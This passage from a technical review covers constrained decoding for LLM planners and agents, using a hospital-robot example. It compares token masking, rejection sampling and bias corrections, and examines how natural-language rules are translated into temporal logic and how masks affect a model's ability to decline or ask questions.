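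Running each finished action through the small action automaton before execution is a sensible precaution in any case, and it takes only one table lookup. Mask engines are complicated programs, and *Pitfalls, Subtleties, and Techniques in Automata-Based Subword-Level Constrained Generation* found subtle errors in existing libraries. Some engines are also designed to accept certain invalid tokens to save time.

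### Models that hide their probabilities

Commercial services usually hide the token probabilities that a mask needs. But a developer can have the service do the masking if it accepts a schema (a formal description of the answer's format) and enforces it while the model generates the answer.

The developer's own program keeps the action automaton. Before each call, it tests every available action, collects those that don't lead to a dead state, and passes them to the service as a fixed list. After the store room, the schema for the contamination rule would be:

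```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "action": {"enum": ["go to store", "go to ward_12", "stop"]}
  },
  "required": ["action"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model returns one entry from the list, the robot carries it out, and the program updates the automaton and builds the next list. The program includes "stop" only when the automaton is in an accepting state. If the list is empty, the program doesn't call the model, since no answer would be permitted. The program doesn't handle tokens, because the service translates the schema into token constraints for its own vocabulary.

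Soteria and the text games in Ray and Goyal's experiment also gave the model a list of permitted actions, but the model could ignore it. An enforced schema makes the list binding and removes the need for retries. Safety Chip's recorded run took 26 calls to GPT-4 for 17 actions. With a list for each step, the same 17 actions and the final stop would take 18 calls. However, this approach needs one call per action even when nothing goes wrong, whereas a program with its own mask can let the model write a whole plan in one go.

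This method guarantees a permitted action only if the service enforces the schema. If the service just adds the schema to the prompt, the model can still choose a forbidden action, so the program must check each answer against the automaton. The developer also can't see the probability the model assigned to each action, which rules out methods that use those probabilities to reweight the permitted actions.

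Fixed lists work best when there are few possible actions. A dozen rooms are easy to list, but calls to a refund tool that takes an order and a payment method are harder. If the customer has 50 orders and the rule ties each one to particular payment methods, the schema needs a separate entry for every permitted pair. An argument such as an amount of money can take too many values to list at all, so the program has to check it after the model has written the call.

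## What masking does to the model's choice of plan

A mask guarantees a permitted plan, but it changes which permitted plan the model is likely to write. With the same model and the same rule, masking forbidden actions at each step can send the robot to a different room than discarding whole plans that break the rule.

### Two stops in the hospital

Suppose the hospital robot makes two stops. The model chooses the store room first with probability 0.8 and the office with probability 0.2. After either one, it chooses the ward with probability 0.9 and the loading dock with probability 0.1. The contamination rule forbids only one of the four possible plans, going from the store room to the ward, but that is the most likely plan, with probability 0.72.

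| Plan | Model alone (%) | Rejecting whole plans (%) | Masking each step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store, ward | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Store, dock | 8 | 29 | 80 |
| Office, ward | 18 | 64 | 18 |
| Office, dock | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The three permitted plans have a total probability of 0.28. Rejection divides each of their probabilities by 0.28, which keeps their proportions the same. The model has to write 1/0.28 ≈ 3.6 plans on average to get one that passes.

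Masking needs only one pass. The mask permits both first stops, because each can still lead to a permitted plan, so the robot goes to the store room 80% of the time. The mask then removes the ward, and the dock gets all the remaining probability, so the robot visits the ward in 18% of plans, compared with 64% under rejection and 90% without the rule.

Greedy decoding has the same problem. With a mask, it outputs "store, dock", although the model gives "office, ward" more than twice the probability. Beam search can find "office, ward", but only if it ranks plans by the model's original probabilities. If it ranks them by the rescaled probabilities, "store, dock" still comes first, with a score of 0.8.

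Rejecting a single action, as SELP does, gives the same probabilities as masking, because the program keeps the earlier steps. To get the probabilities in the rejection column, the program must discard the whole plan and start again, which may be impossible once the robot has moved. Re-prompting generally gives neither set of probabilities, because the error message changes what the model is likely to write.

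### The missing factor

The rejection column is the exact conditional distribution, meaning the model's own probabilities over whole plans, restricted to the permitted ones and rescaled. If $P(w)$ is the model's probability for plan $w$ and $C$ is the set of permitted plans, then

$$P(w \mid C) = \frac{P(w)}{Z} \;\text{ for } w \in C, \qquad Z = \sum_{w' \in C} P(w')$$

and every other plan has a probability of zero. Kapoor and colleagues set this distribution as the ideal for SafeDec, but a hard mask doesn't generally produce it.

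To write plans with these probabilities one step at a time, a program needs to know how likely the model is to finish legally from each point. Let $h(u)$ be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the prefix $u$, would complete a permitted plan. By Bayes' rule, the exact probability of the next action or token $v$ is

$$P(v \mid u, C) = p(v \mid u)\,\frac{h(uv)}{h(u)}$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.1 after the store room, 1 after the office and 0.28 at the start. The exact probability of going to the store room first is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.28 ≈ 0.29, and the probability of going to the office first is 0.2 × 1 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

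A mask checks only whether $h$ is zero. It treats every other continuation as if $h$ were 1. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted continuations at step $t$, the masked probability of a permitted plan with $n$ steps is

$$q(w) = \frac{P(w)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

Rejection divides every plan's probability by the same number, but masking divides it by a number that depends on the plan's steps. For "store, dock" the divisor is 1 × 0.1, so the plan becomes ten times as likely. For both office plans the divisor is 1, so their probabilities don't change.

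*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling from the exact distribution and called $h$ the "expected future grammaticality". It also explained why $h$ is hard to compute. A program can work out the grammar's part one step at a time, but the model's probability for each token depends on all the text before it, so finding $h$ exactly would generally mean running the model on every possible ending.

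### Adding the delivery to the specification

Suppose the robot must also visit the ward, still in two stops. A plan that starts in the store room can no longer succeed, so $h$ after the store room drops from 0.1 to zero. The mask removes the store room at the first stop, and the robot goes to the office. At the second stop, the mask must also remove the dock, because going there would end the plan without a visit to the ward.

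Only "office, ward" remains, so both methods now choose it every time. Rejection must sample 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 plans on average to find it, while masking still needs one pass. A mask can't account for the model's strong preference for the ward, but it can enforce a visit to the ward if the specification requires one.

The mask can remove the dock only if the program counts the steps. The safety automaton alone would still be in a live state after "office, dock", because a longer plan could visit the ward later.

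### When the two methods nearly agree

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the exact probabilities at a step if and only if $h$ is the same for every permitted continuation. This can happen even if the model often breaks the rule. For example, if the robot had a 10% chance of finishing legally after the office, as it does after the store room, both methods would choose the store room first 80% of the time.

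They also show that the distortion at one step, measured by KL divergence, can't exceed the logarithm of the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of $h$. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For the first stop in the example, the ratio is 10, so the limit is about 2.3, and the actual divergence is 0.57.

The two methods also nearly agree if the model rarely breaks the rule. Both give each permitted plan at least the probability it had without enforcement, and those original probabilities sum to $Z$. If the masked model always finishes its plans, the two methods' probabilities for any outcome therefore differ by at most $1 - Z$. For example, if 1% of the model's plans break the rule, the choice of method changes the chance of reaching the ward by at most one percentage point.

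In the original example, this limit is 72 points, and the largest actual difference is 51. If the model chose the ward only 5% of the time after the store room, the robot would still go to the store room first in 80% of plans under masking and 79% under rejection.

Adaptive rejection, the procedure that SELP uses, also takes little computation when violations are rare. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) applied it to the tokens of program code, where it was more than three times as fast as building a new token automaton for each part of the program.

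Masking never makes a permitted plan less likely than it would be with no enforcement. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) makes a similar argument about the final answer after a fixed piece of reasoning, where a constraint moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones. In the hospital example, "office, ward" has an 18% chance with or without the mask. Masking does worse only when compared with rejection, which would have raised that chance to 64%.

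The gap can be much larger when the model rarely obeys the constraint. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured it for Qwen3-8B on formats small enough to list every valid output. They used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, and reached 0.996 for sequences of balanced brackets. Without a mask, the model would have completed a valid bracket sequence about once in ten million attempts.

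Some faster ways of generating text have the same bias. Nie and colleagues prove this for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them. If the larger model checks the drafted tokens against masked probabilities, the output follows the masked distribution. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) finds a similar bias in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds. Even if each round follows the constraint exactly, the rounds together don't produce the exact distribution.

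### When rejection costs too much

The average number of attempts, $1/Z$, can grow quickly with the length of the plan. If each of 20 steps has an independent 10% chance of breaking the rule, 12% of plans pass and the model needs about eight attempts. If the chance is 50% per step, it needs about a million. The program can abandon a plan as soon as it reaches a dead state, so the model generates less text, but this doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

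*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of outputs are valid in many tasks with a strict format, so getting one valid output takes more than 100 attempts on average. It would take about ten million attempts for the bracket sequences that Nie and colleagues tested.

Park and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty with ASAp, an algorithm that starts as ordinary masking and learns from each output. Suppose the first plan goes through the store room. The program masks the ward and records that the ward had a probability of 0.9, so $h$ after the store room is at most 0.1. For the next plan, it multiplies the probability of the store room by 0.1 and rescales, which gives the exact value of 0.29. In a larger problem, these upper limits approach the true values of $h$ as the program generates more outputs.

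This is of limited use when a robot needs only one plan, because the first plan is as biased as it would be with ordinary masking. The records also apply only to the prompt they were collected on, since a new command changes the model's probabilities.

CARS, an algorithm developed by Parys and colleagues, gives an exact result from the first accepted plan. It lets the model write without a mask and rejects forbidden plans, but it also records every forbidden continuation it finds and subtracts their probability from later attempts. In the hospital, the first attempt is "store, ward" 72% of the time. CARS then rules out that plan, so the second attempt is certain to pass. CARS gives the permitted plans the same probabilities as ordinary rejection does, but takes 1.72 attempts on average instead of 3.6.

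Parys and colleagues also had models write test files for a database program. In some cases, an earlier method that recorded only the rejected outputs still rejected over 99% of attempts after 1,000 samples. CARS reduced the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, so each valid file still takes about 3 to 20 attempts.

### Masks with a length limit and look-ahead

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of ordinary masks. One is that the output can reach its length limit before it is valid, for example if the model keeps opening braces in a JSON object.

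Their first change is a mask that accounts for the number of tokens left. For each position in the output, the program repeats the backward search that finds dead states, so the mask permits a token only if a valid ending still fits in the remaining space. In the two-stop delivery, the same calculation over actions removes the dock at the second stop.

This mask still tests only whether $h$ is zero. To estimate the actual values, Dang and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text. It has a fixed number of hidden states and is in one of them at a time. At each step it moves to a new state with fixed probabilities and produces a token with probabilities that depend only on that state. They trained it on two million outputs from the language model to produce similar text.

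The simpler model makes it possible to add up the probabilities of all valid endings without listing them, because its future depends only on the current hidden state. Let $b_t(z, s)$ be the probability of ending in an accepting state at position $n$, given hidden state $z$ and automaton state $s$ after $t$ tokens. The program sets $b_n(z, s)$ to 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others, and then works backwards:

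$$b_t(z,s) = \sum_{z'} A(z,z') \sum_v B(z',v)\; b_{t+1}\big(z', \delta(s,v)\big)$$

Here $A$ contains the probabilities of moving between hidden states, $B$ contains the probabilities of the tokens in each hidden state, and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition function. From these, the program can estimate how likely each next token is to lead to a valid ending. It then combines the language model's probabilities with those of the hidden Markov model, restricted to valid outputs, using a weight the developer must tune.

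The look-ahead in Meta-Ctrl is simpler, because it counts the possible continuations without weighting them by the model's probabilities. In the hospital, one of two second stops is permitted after the store room, and both are permitted after the office. Counting them would lower the probability of the store room as the first stop from 80% to 67%. This is closer to the exact 29% but still far from it, because counting ignores the model's strong preference for the ward.

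Dang and colleagues' method also works with nondeterministic automata. The nondeterministic automaton for their SQL grammar had about 32,000 states at the token level, but the program ran out of memory trying to build the deterministic version.

### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

An estimate of $h$ from a simpler model is never perfect, so Dang and colleagues corrected the remaining bias with sequential Monte Carlo. This method writes several partial outputs, called particles, at the same time. At each step, the program does the following:

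1. It extends each particle by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution such as the masked probabilities.
2. It gives each particle a weight that corrects for the difference between the proposal and the model. With an ordinary mask, the weight is $Z_t$, the total probability of the tokens that the mask permitted at that step.
3. It draws a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. Particles with high weights may get several copies, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

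Suppose ten particles plan the robot's two stops, with one action per step. After the first step, eight are in the store room and two are in the office. All have a weight of 1, because the mask has removed nothing yet. At the second step, the eight in the store room must go to the dock, and each gets a weight of 0.1. The two that started in the office each keep a weight of 1. The store-room plans now have 0.8 of the total weight of 2.8, or 29%, which matches the exact distribution.

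The correction is incomplete when there are few particles. Four particles have a 41% chance of all starting in the store room, and reweighting can't bring back a plan that no particle contains. Overall, the method chooses "store, dock" 80% of the time with one particle, 52% with four and 34% with 16. Good look-ahead starts more particles in the office, so fewer are needed.

### A small gain on function calls

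Dang and colleagues tested their methods on 1,000 function calls written by Llama-3.1-8B, with a limit of 128 tokens. With an ordinary mask and four particles, 95.26% of the JSON calls were valid. Using 16 particles raised this to only 95.40%. The mask with a length limit raised the share of valid calls to 100%, with or without look-ahead.

An accurate call also has to name the right function and give the right arguments. The table uses results from Dang and colleagues' conference poster. Slowdown in the table is the time per token relative to the model without constraints.

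| Method | Accuracy, 1 particle (%) | 4 particles (%) | 16 particles (%) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 66.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 | 1.08 |
| Look-ahead, 1,024 hidden states | 65.4 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 3.11 |
| Look-ahead, 16,384 hidden states | 66.5 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 10.2 |

With four particles, the best look-ahead raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but the difference between methods is probably more certain than that because the methods ran on the same tasks. With one particle, look-ahead made almost no difference or slightly lowered accuracy. With the ordinary mask, going from one particle to 16 raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but the model then had to write 16 outputs.

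Part of the small gain in accuracy may come from the length limit, which made the remaining 4.74% of calls valid. Even if the whole gain came from these calls, only about a quarter of them would have become correct.

The results for SQL queries were similar. Look-ahead lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2% with one particle but raised it from 65.4% to 67.9% with four.

Look-ahead may help more with other constraints than with function calls. If the model already follows the function-call format most of the time, $h$ is high for most continuations and there is little bias to correct. The gain could be larger for a rule that forbids the model's most likely plan, as in the hospital example, but Dang and colleagues did not test rules about the order of actions.

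### Cheaper corrections

Nie and colleagues estimated $h$ without a hidden Markov model by looking one token ahead. For each possible next token, their program adds up the probabilities of the tokens that would be permitted after it. To avoid running the model again, it uses the probabilities from the current step in place of those from the next step.

This shortcut took less than half a millisecond per token. In a test with brackets, it reduced the total variation distance only from 0.418 to 0.359, while a nearly exact calculation reduced it to 0.014. For some JSON formats, the shortcut increased the bias.

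Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small model to estimate $h$. Their system, SHIM, starts with 1,000 outputs generated without a mask. For each token, it records the state of the grammar's parser and whether the finished output was valid. A logistic regression learns to predict validity from the parser's state, any partly written word and the next token. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the predicted probability to the token's logit. The mask stays in place, so a poor prediction can't admit a forbidden token.

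They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars for logical formulas:

| Method | Average KL divergence from the exact distribution | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM was closer to the exact distribution than the ordinary mask was on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also slightly faster, probably because it avoided choices that force the model to write a long ending. ASAp approaches the exact distribution in the long run, but after 100 samples it still did worse than the ordinary mask on 11 grammars.

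SHIM came closer than the ordinary mask on three of four SQL tasks. The exception was the only query that combined two tables, where a correct continuation depends on which table each column belongs to.

The same idea could work for a safety rule, with the automaton's state in place of the parser's. Out of 1,000 plans written without a mask, about 800 would start in the store room, and about 80 of those would obey the contamination rule. This gives the right estimate, 0.1, for the chance that a plan starting there obeys the rule. A developer could reuse these plans for a new rule by checking them against the new rule's automaton, as long as the rule was not part of the prompt. But the estimate also depends on the user's request. The model is more likely to choose the ward if a patient is waiting for medicine than if the robot is collecting rubbish.

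### Training the model under the mask

Another option is to train the model so that its most likely outputs fit the constraint. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that would most likely call something a "great" or "huge" success, but whose grammar permits neither word. Greedy decoding picks the most likely permitted word, "real", and then continues with "disaster", so the output follows the grammar but reverses the meaning.

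Their method uses reinforcement learning and needs no correct answers. For each input, the model writes three outputs under the mask, and beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how likely it is given the input and on how well the input can be reconstructed from it. The second score discourages outputs that are likely but too generic to be useful. Training then makes the higher-scoring outputs in each group more likely.

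The frozen copy computes both scores without the mask. If it used the masked probabilities, an output could score well just because the mask had removed the alternatives, as with "store, dock".

Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written sign-language symbols, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text. Training raised the scores of greedy decoding under the mask in all nine combinations of model and task, by 1.0 to 22.8 points and by 9.8 on average. The trained models take no longer to generate an output, since all the extra computation happens during training.

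Training on both scores was necessary. The 8-billion-parameter model's score for finding names fell from 75.2 to 59.7 when it trained only on reconstructing the input, but was 78.7 when it trained on both. Beam search without any training did better on this task, at 85.7.

Tuccio and colleagues also compared the trained 1-billion-parameter model with methods that generate ten outputs for each input. One of these, importance sampling, weights the outputs to correct the bias that masking introduces and also uses the reconstruction score.

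| Method | Sign-language symbols | Abstracts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, greedy decoding | 33.9 | 38.6 | 43.4 |
| Importance sampling, ten outputs | 30.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 |
| Training under the mask, one output | 55.4 | 40.0 | 57.7 |

Importance sampling did better than greedy decoding on two tasks but worse on the third. Correcting the bias brings the outputs closer to what the original model would have written under the constraint, which helps only if the model's preferences are good. Training changes those preferences to improve the outputs, not to match the original model's exact conditional distribution.

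A new grammar requires new training, as a new safety rule does for SafeVLA.

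## Whether the formal rule says what the user meant

Every guarantee in these systems is relative to a specification, and often a language model writes that specification from the user's own sentence. A plan can therefore satisfy the formula and still be wrong for the user. Suppose a nurse tells the hospital robot, "Once you've been in the store room, stay out of the ward." This can go wrong in three ways:

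- The formula is wrong. The translator leaves out the outer "always" and writes $\text{store} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{ward}$, which applies only if the robot starts in the store room. The plan "washroom, store room, ward" then passes.
- The formula is right but omits something the nurse took for granted. She mentioned only the ward, but she wouldn't want the robot to go from the store room to an operating theatre either.
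- The plan satisfies the formula in a way she would reject. If she also asked for a delivery to the ward, a robot that tours every other room first and arrives hours later has still met $F\,\text{ward}$.

It can be hard to tell whether the nurse left out a rule or just dislikes the plan, because the nurse could state almost any objection as another rule. In practice nobody writes down every preference, so the model decides the rest, and a mask can distort the model's ranking of plans, as when it made the robot skip the ward. Most research on translation deals only with wrong formulas, which are the easiest errors to score because a program can compare the formulas with a reference.

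### How SELP votes on a translation

SELP's translator is CodeLlama2-7b, a small model for program code that Wu and colleagues trained on 22,662 pairs of commands and formulas. The system replaces place names with letters before translating, so "Head to Walmart and then CVS" becomes "Head to A and then B", and the formula is $F(A \wedge F\,B)$. It then uses a procedure called equivalence voting:

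1. A language model explains the command and rewords it to make the order of events explicit. It does this 20 times.
2. The translator writes 10 formulas for each rewording, 200 in all.
3. A program uses the logic tool Spot to find out which formulas are equivalent, and puts those in the same group.
4. The largest group wins, and SELP uses its formula as the specification.

The program has to group formulas by meaning because many different formulas can express the same rule. For example, $G\,\neg\text{ward}$ and $\neg F\,\text{ward}$ are equivalent, and counting them separately would split the vote.

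Wu and colleagues measured how often translations were correct on their own two task sets and on two older sets of crowd-sourced commands, OSM and Cleanup World.

| | Drone | Tabletop | OSM | Cleanup World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without voting (%) | 88.4 | 87.4 | 92.7 | 91.0 |
| With voting (%) | 98.0 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96.0 |

Voting removed 83% of the errors on the drone commands and 62% on the tabletop commands, but only a little over half on the crowd-sourced ones. For the drone and tabletop commands, a program generated formulas and described them in English, and a language model then reworded the descriptions. These commands may be more regular than what people write.

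### When the same mistake wins the vote

Wu and colleagues argue that majority voting makes a translator highly reliable if it is right more than half the time. If each of 200 formulas had an independent 60% chance of being right, the right ones would be in the majority more than 99% of the time. Even a majority may not be necessary, since the wrong formulas could be split among many small groups.

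The argument holds only if the translator's errors are independent, and SELP's results show that they are not. If each of 200 votes had an independent 88.4% chance of being right, the winning formula would practically never be wrong. But voting chose the wrong formula for 2.0% of the drone commands and 4.8% of the tabletop commands, so the translator must have repeated the same mistake on those.

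The 50% condition therefore has to hold for each command, not just on average. A translator that always gets 90 of 100 commands right and always gives the same wrong translation for each of the other 10 has an average accuracy of 90%, and voting would not improve it.

Rewording the command 20 times should make the errors less alike, but the same misreading can still win the vote. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B three versions of one requirement. The model translated both "Every message is eventually delivered" and "Every message will sooner or later be delivered" as $G\,F\,\text{delivered}$. The right formula is $G(\text{message} \rightarrow F\,\text{delivered})$. The model's version requires deliveries to go on forever, even if nobody sends a message. "No message is left undelivered" produced a different wrong formula, so a vote among the three would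 have chosen $G\,F\,\text{delivered}$ by two to one.

Some sentences have no single right translation. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. Voting picks the reading the model produces most often, which may not be the one the user meant.

The program could still use the group sizes to decide when to ask the user which reading is right, for example when 110 formulas express one reading and 80 express another. SELP doesn't do this, and Wu and colleagues list the lack of a feedback mechanism among its limitations.

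### Writing the formula as a program

*LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write a short Python program instead of a formula, because language models are trained on far more code than temporal logic. The model explains the command in a comment and then writes calls to ready-made functions for "and", "always" and the other operators. Running the program prints the formula. If the Python contains an error, the model receives the error message and tries again.

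On three public datasets, the method translated between 98.9% and 99.9% of the commands correctly. Rabiei and colleagues then gave a real wheeled robot 45 commands of increasing difficulty. The robot carried out all 35 that named their objects, including those with rules about order. The other 10 depended on context, such as "It's valentine's day and I have no date. Let's watch a romcom," and the robot failed on 3 of them.

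All three failures came from formulas that were valid but had the wrong meaning. The smaller GPT-4o-mini also never produced an invalid formula with this method, yet it succeeded on only 27% of the commands with rules about order and none of the ambiguous ones. Without the written explanation, GPT-4o's success on the commands with rules about order fell from 100% to 60%.

A formula can also be stricter than the user intended. Rabiei and colleagues tested their planner on game maps with instructions to complete several objectives in order. On some maps, the only route to an early objective crossed a later one. The formula did not allow this, so the planner found no path, although a player would probably not mind crossing a later objective on the way.

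### Examples, syntax masks and conflict checks

LTLGuard translates requirements into LTL formulas using models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. It adds similar requirements with known formulas to the prompt, masks tokens that would break LTL syntax, and returns parsing errors to the model. On 70 requirements, the best combination of these techniques raised the share of correct formulas from 68.5% to 78.6% for Qwen2.5-14B.

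The results for Mistral-Nemo-12B show what the syntax mask contributed:

| Setup | Valid formulas (%) | Correct formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51.4 | 31.4 |
| Grammar in the prompt | 17.1 | 5.7 |
| Grammar in the prompt, with mask | 85.7 | 27.1 |
| Same, with similar examples | 92.8 | 67.1 |

With the grammar and the mask, the model produced far more valid formulas than it did alone, but slightly fewer correct ones. Adding the examples then more than doubled the share of correct formulas.

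The examples can also determine how the model interprets an ambiguous sentence. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could refer to times when neither a nor b holds or to times when at least one doesn't. The model followed the reading in the stored example, and its translation changed when Andresel and colleagues changed that example. Voting can't detect this, because every sample based on the same example shares its reading.

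On a benchmark of 36 difficult sentences, LTLGuard translated 75.0% correctly into formal rules when its examples included close matches and 50.0% when they did not. Counting other plausible readings as correct raised the 50.0% to 63.9%. An earlier system, nl2spec, let users correct parts of the translation. On the same benchmark, this raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 86.1% with one model and from 47.2% to 58.3% with another, which is good evidence for involving the user.

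LTLGuard also checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. In one test, the requirements were that every request must be granted, that no request shall be granted, and that some request will be made. The model mistranslated the second as "there will be no requests", which contradicted the third, so the check exposed the error. The check can only find errors that cause a contradiction, so the nurse's rule without its outer "always" would pass, because the robot can easily satisfy it.

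### Rules written by a model for Agent-C

A company's written policy is usually more explicit than a user's command. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into Agent-C's rule language. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules gave the same results as the hand-written ones. The agent obeyed the rules in every run and completed 42.11% of the tasks while doing so. The two sets of rules differed because Claude tended to add checks that the rules for other tools already covered.

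This is encouraging, but it is one test on one policy. The equal scores show that the model's rules didn't interfere with ordinary tasks. They are weaker evidence that no rules are missing, because a missing rule affects the score only if the agent tries something the rule would have forbidden. Tests with malicious customers would be more informative, but Kamath and colleagues report results for the model's rules only on the ordinary shop tasks.

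### How a bad rule shows itself

Suppose the translator confuses two rooms and bans the robot from the pharmacy instead of the ward, and the user then asks for medicine. Under re-prompting, the model proposes "go to the pharmacy" and the program rejects it with an explanation. The model may propose it again or reply that it can't get the medicine anywhere else. Anyone reading the record can see that the program keeps rejecting a sensible action, and can check the rule.

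When the mask is computed in advance, the record contains only a plan with no violations and no sign of a conflict. The user may notice that the medicine is missing, but could easily blame the model.

A developer can make a mask's effects visible by logging them. SELP and Agent-C test finished proposals even when they have access to the model's probabilities, so their programs could record each rejection. A program with a full mask could record how much probability the mask removes at each step.

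*Repair, Not Improvement* measured this quantity, which it calls the masked mass, for models choosing among tools. It strongly predicted whether the mask would harm the answer, but only above about 0.48. In the hospital example, the mask removes 0.9 of the probability after the store room, so an alarm set at 0.5 would go off. The alarm doesn't show whether the rule or the model is at fault, so a person still has to check.

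The same is true of re-prompting. Safety Chip sends its explanations to the planning model, which can't change the rule. Neither approach reveals a missing rule, since the program has nothing to reject.

### Declining and asking as actions

A model should be able to ask a question or decline a task when there are signs of a misunderstanding. If the mask permits only room names, the model can do neither. Agent-C avoids this by letting the model write plain text instead of a tool call. In one test, a customer wanted to return a laptop from someone else's order. The program rejected Qwen3-14B's attempt to read the order, and the model identified the return as unauthorised and eventually passed the case to a human.

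An output format can remove abilities that its designer never meant to restrict. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gave models tasks that required tools. Every open model used the tools in all sessions when no answer format was enforced, but none made a valid tool call when one was, although the tools were still available. The Qwen models failed because the format never permitted the angle bracket that opens a tool call.

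A constraint may make a model less likely to decline when it should, even if "decline" is a permitted answer. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), Qwen2.5-3B had to choose a tool or answer "None". When a mask restricted it to those options, its accuracy on questions that no tool could answer fell from 83.6% to 60.9%.

*Repair, Not Improvement* studied this in more detail with three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean. It used 200 questions that one of ten tools could answer and 200 that none of them could. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the models chose from the list instead of answering freely.

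| Model | Declining, English | Declining, Korean | Choosing a tool, English | Choosing a tool, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −29.5 | −0.5 | +17.0 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −26.5 | −24.5 | +11.2 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | −8.8 | +1.5 | +59.6 | +62.7 |

The models got better at choosing a tool in all six cases, but worse at declining to use one in four of them. The other two changes in declining are small enough to be chance. The mask seems to make these models more likely to act. Larger models may behave differently, since the loss in declining in English was smallest for the largest of the three.

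A robot also needs a way to decline that works with the automaton. Under the delivery goal, the program permits stopping only after a visit to the ward, so a robot that should decline can't. It is better to find the dead states from the original specification and then add "decline" to the permitted actions at every step. If the goal were instead changed to $F\,\text{ward} \vee F\,\text{declined}$, the robot could still satisfy it by declining after a first trip to the store room. The automaton would then no longer be in a dead state after that trip, so the mask would permit it even though it makes the delivery impossible.

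Asking the user a question can be another action that is always available and leaves the automaton in the same state. If the answer changes the rule, the program has to compile a new automaton and run the earlier actions through it. The program also needs a limit on questions, or the model could keep asking forever. In the experiments on declining, the models had no way to ask a question. Agent-C's agent could ask the simulated customer questions, but Kamath and colleagues did not report whether enforcement changed how often it did.

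### Does a mask make the model reason worse?

Much of the accuracy loss that people attribute to masks comes from asking for a format in the prompt. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested six models on three tasks with four output formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% when the models answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. The mask raised the share of answers in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the models more accurate.

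*Constrained Decoding* found no such loss when it kept the prompt, the format and the written reasoning the same and masked only the final answer. In one task, six Qwen models had to join the last letters of several names, and the mask raised their accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. The accompanying proof that a mask can't lower the chance of a correct answer assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer. A wrong safety formula violates this assumption if it forbids the plan the user wanted.

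Small models may also need unconstrained text to work out an answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid format can produce a wrong answer in a valid form, which is harder to notice than broken output. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to the final output. In a robot planner, this also leaves a useful record of conflicts between the model's reasoning and the rule. For example, the model can write that the medicine is in the pharmacy before the mask stops it from going there.

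### Who judged the plans

None of the studies of SELP, LTLCodeGen, LTLGuard or Agent-C reports asking users to judge the resulting plans. Wu and colleagues scored SELP's plans against the formal specification, so a plan that followed a correct formula counted as a success even if a user would have disliked it. Andresel and colleagues compared formulas with reference formulas and did not produce plans. Kamath and colleagues used the benchmark's own success test, with another language model playing the customer.

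Rabiei and colleagues came closest to checking whether the formal rule says what the user meant. They inspected the robot's path by eye and counted a plan as a failure if it did not match what the user intended. This can catch a wrong formula or an obvious omission, but they don't report ratings from the users themselves.

A better test would have people give commands in their own words and then compare the plans from a mask, from re-prompting and from the model alone, without knowing which method produced each plan. They could also mark their objections to each plan, so that researchers could check whether each objection came from a wrong formula, a missing rule or a poor choice among the permitted plans.
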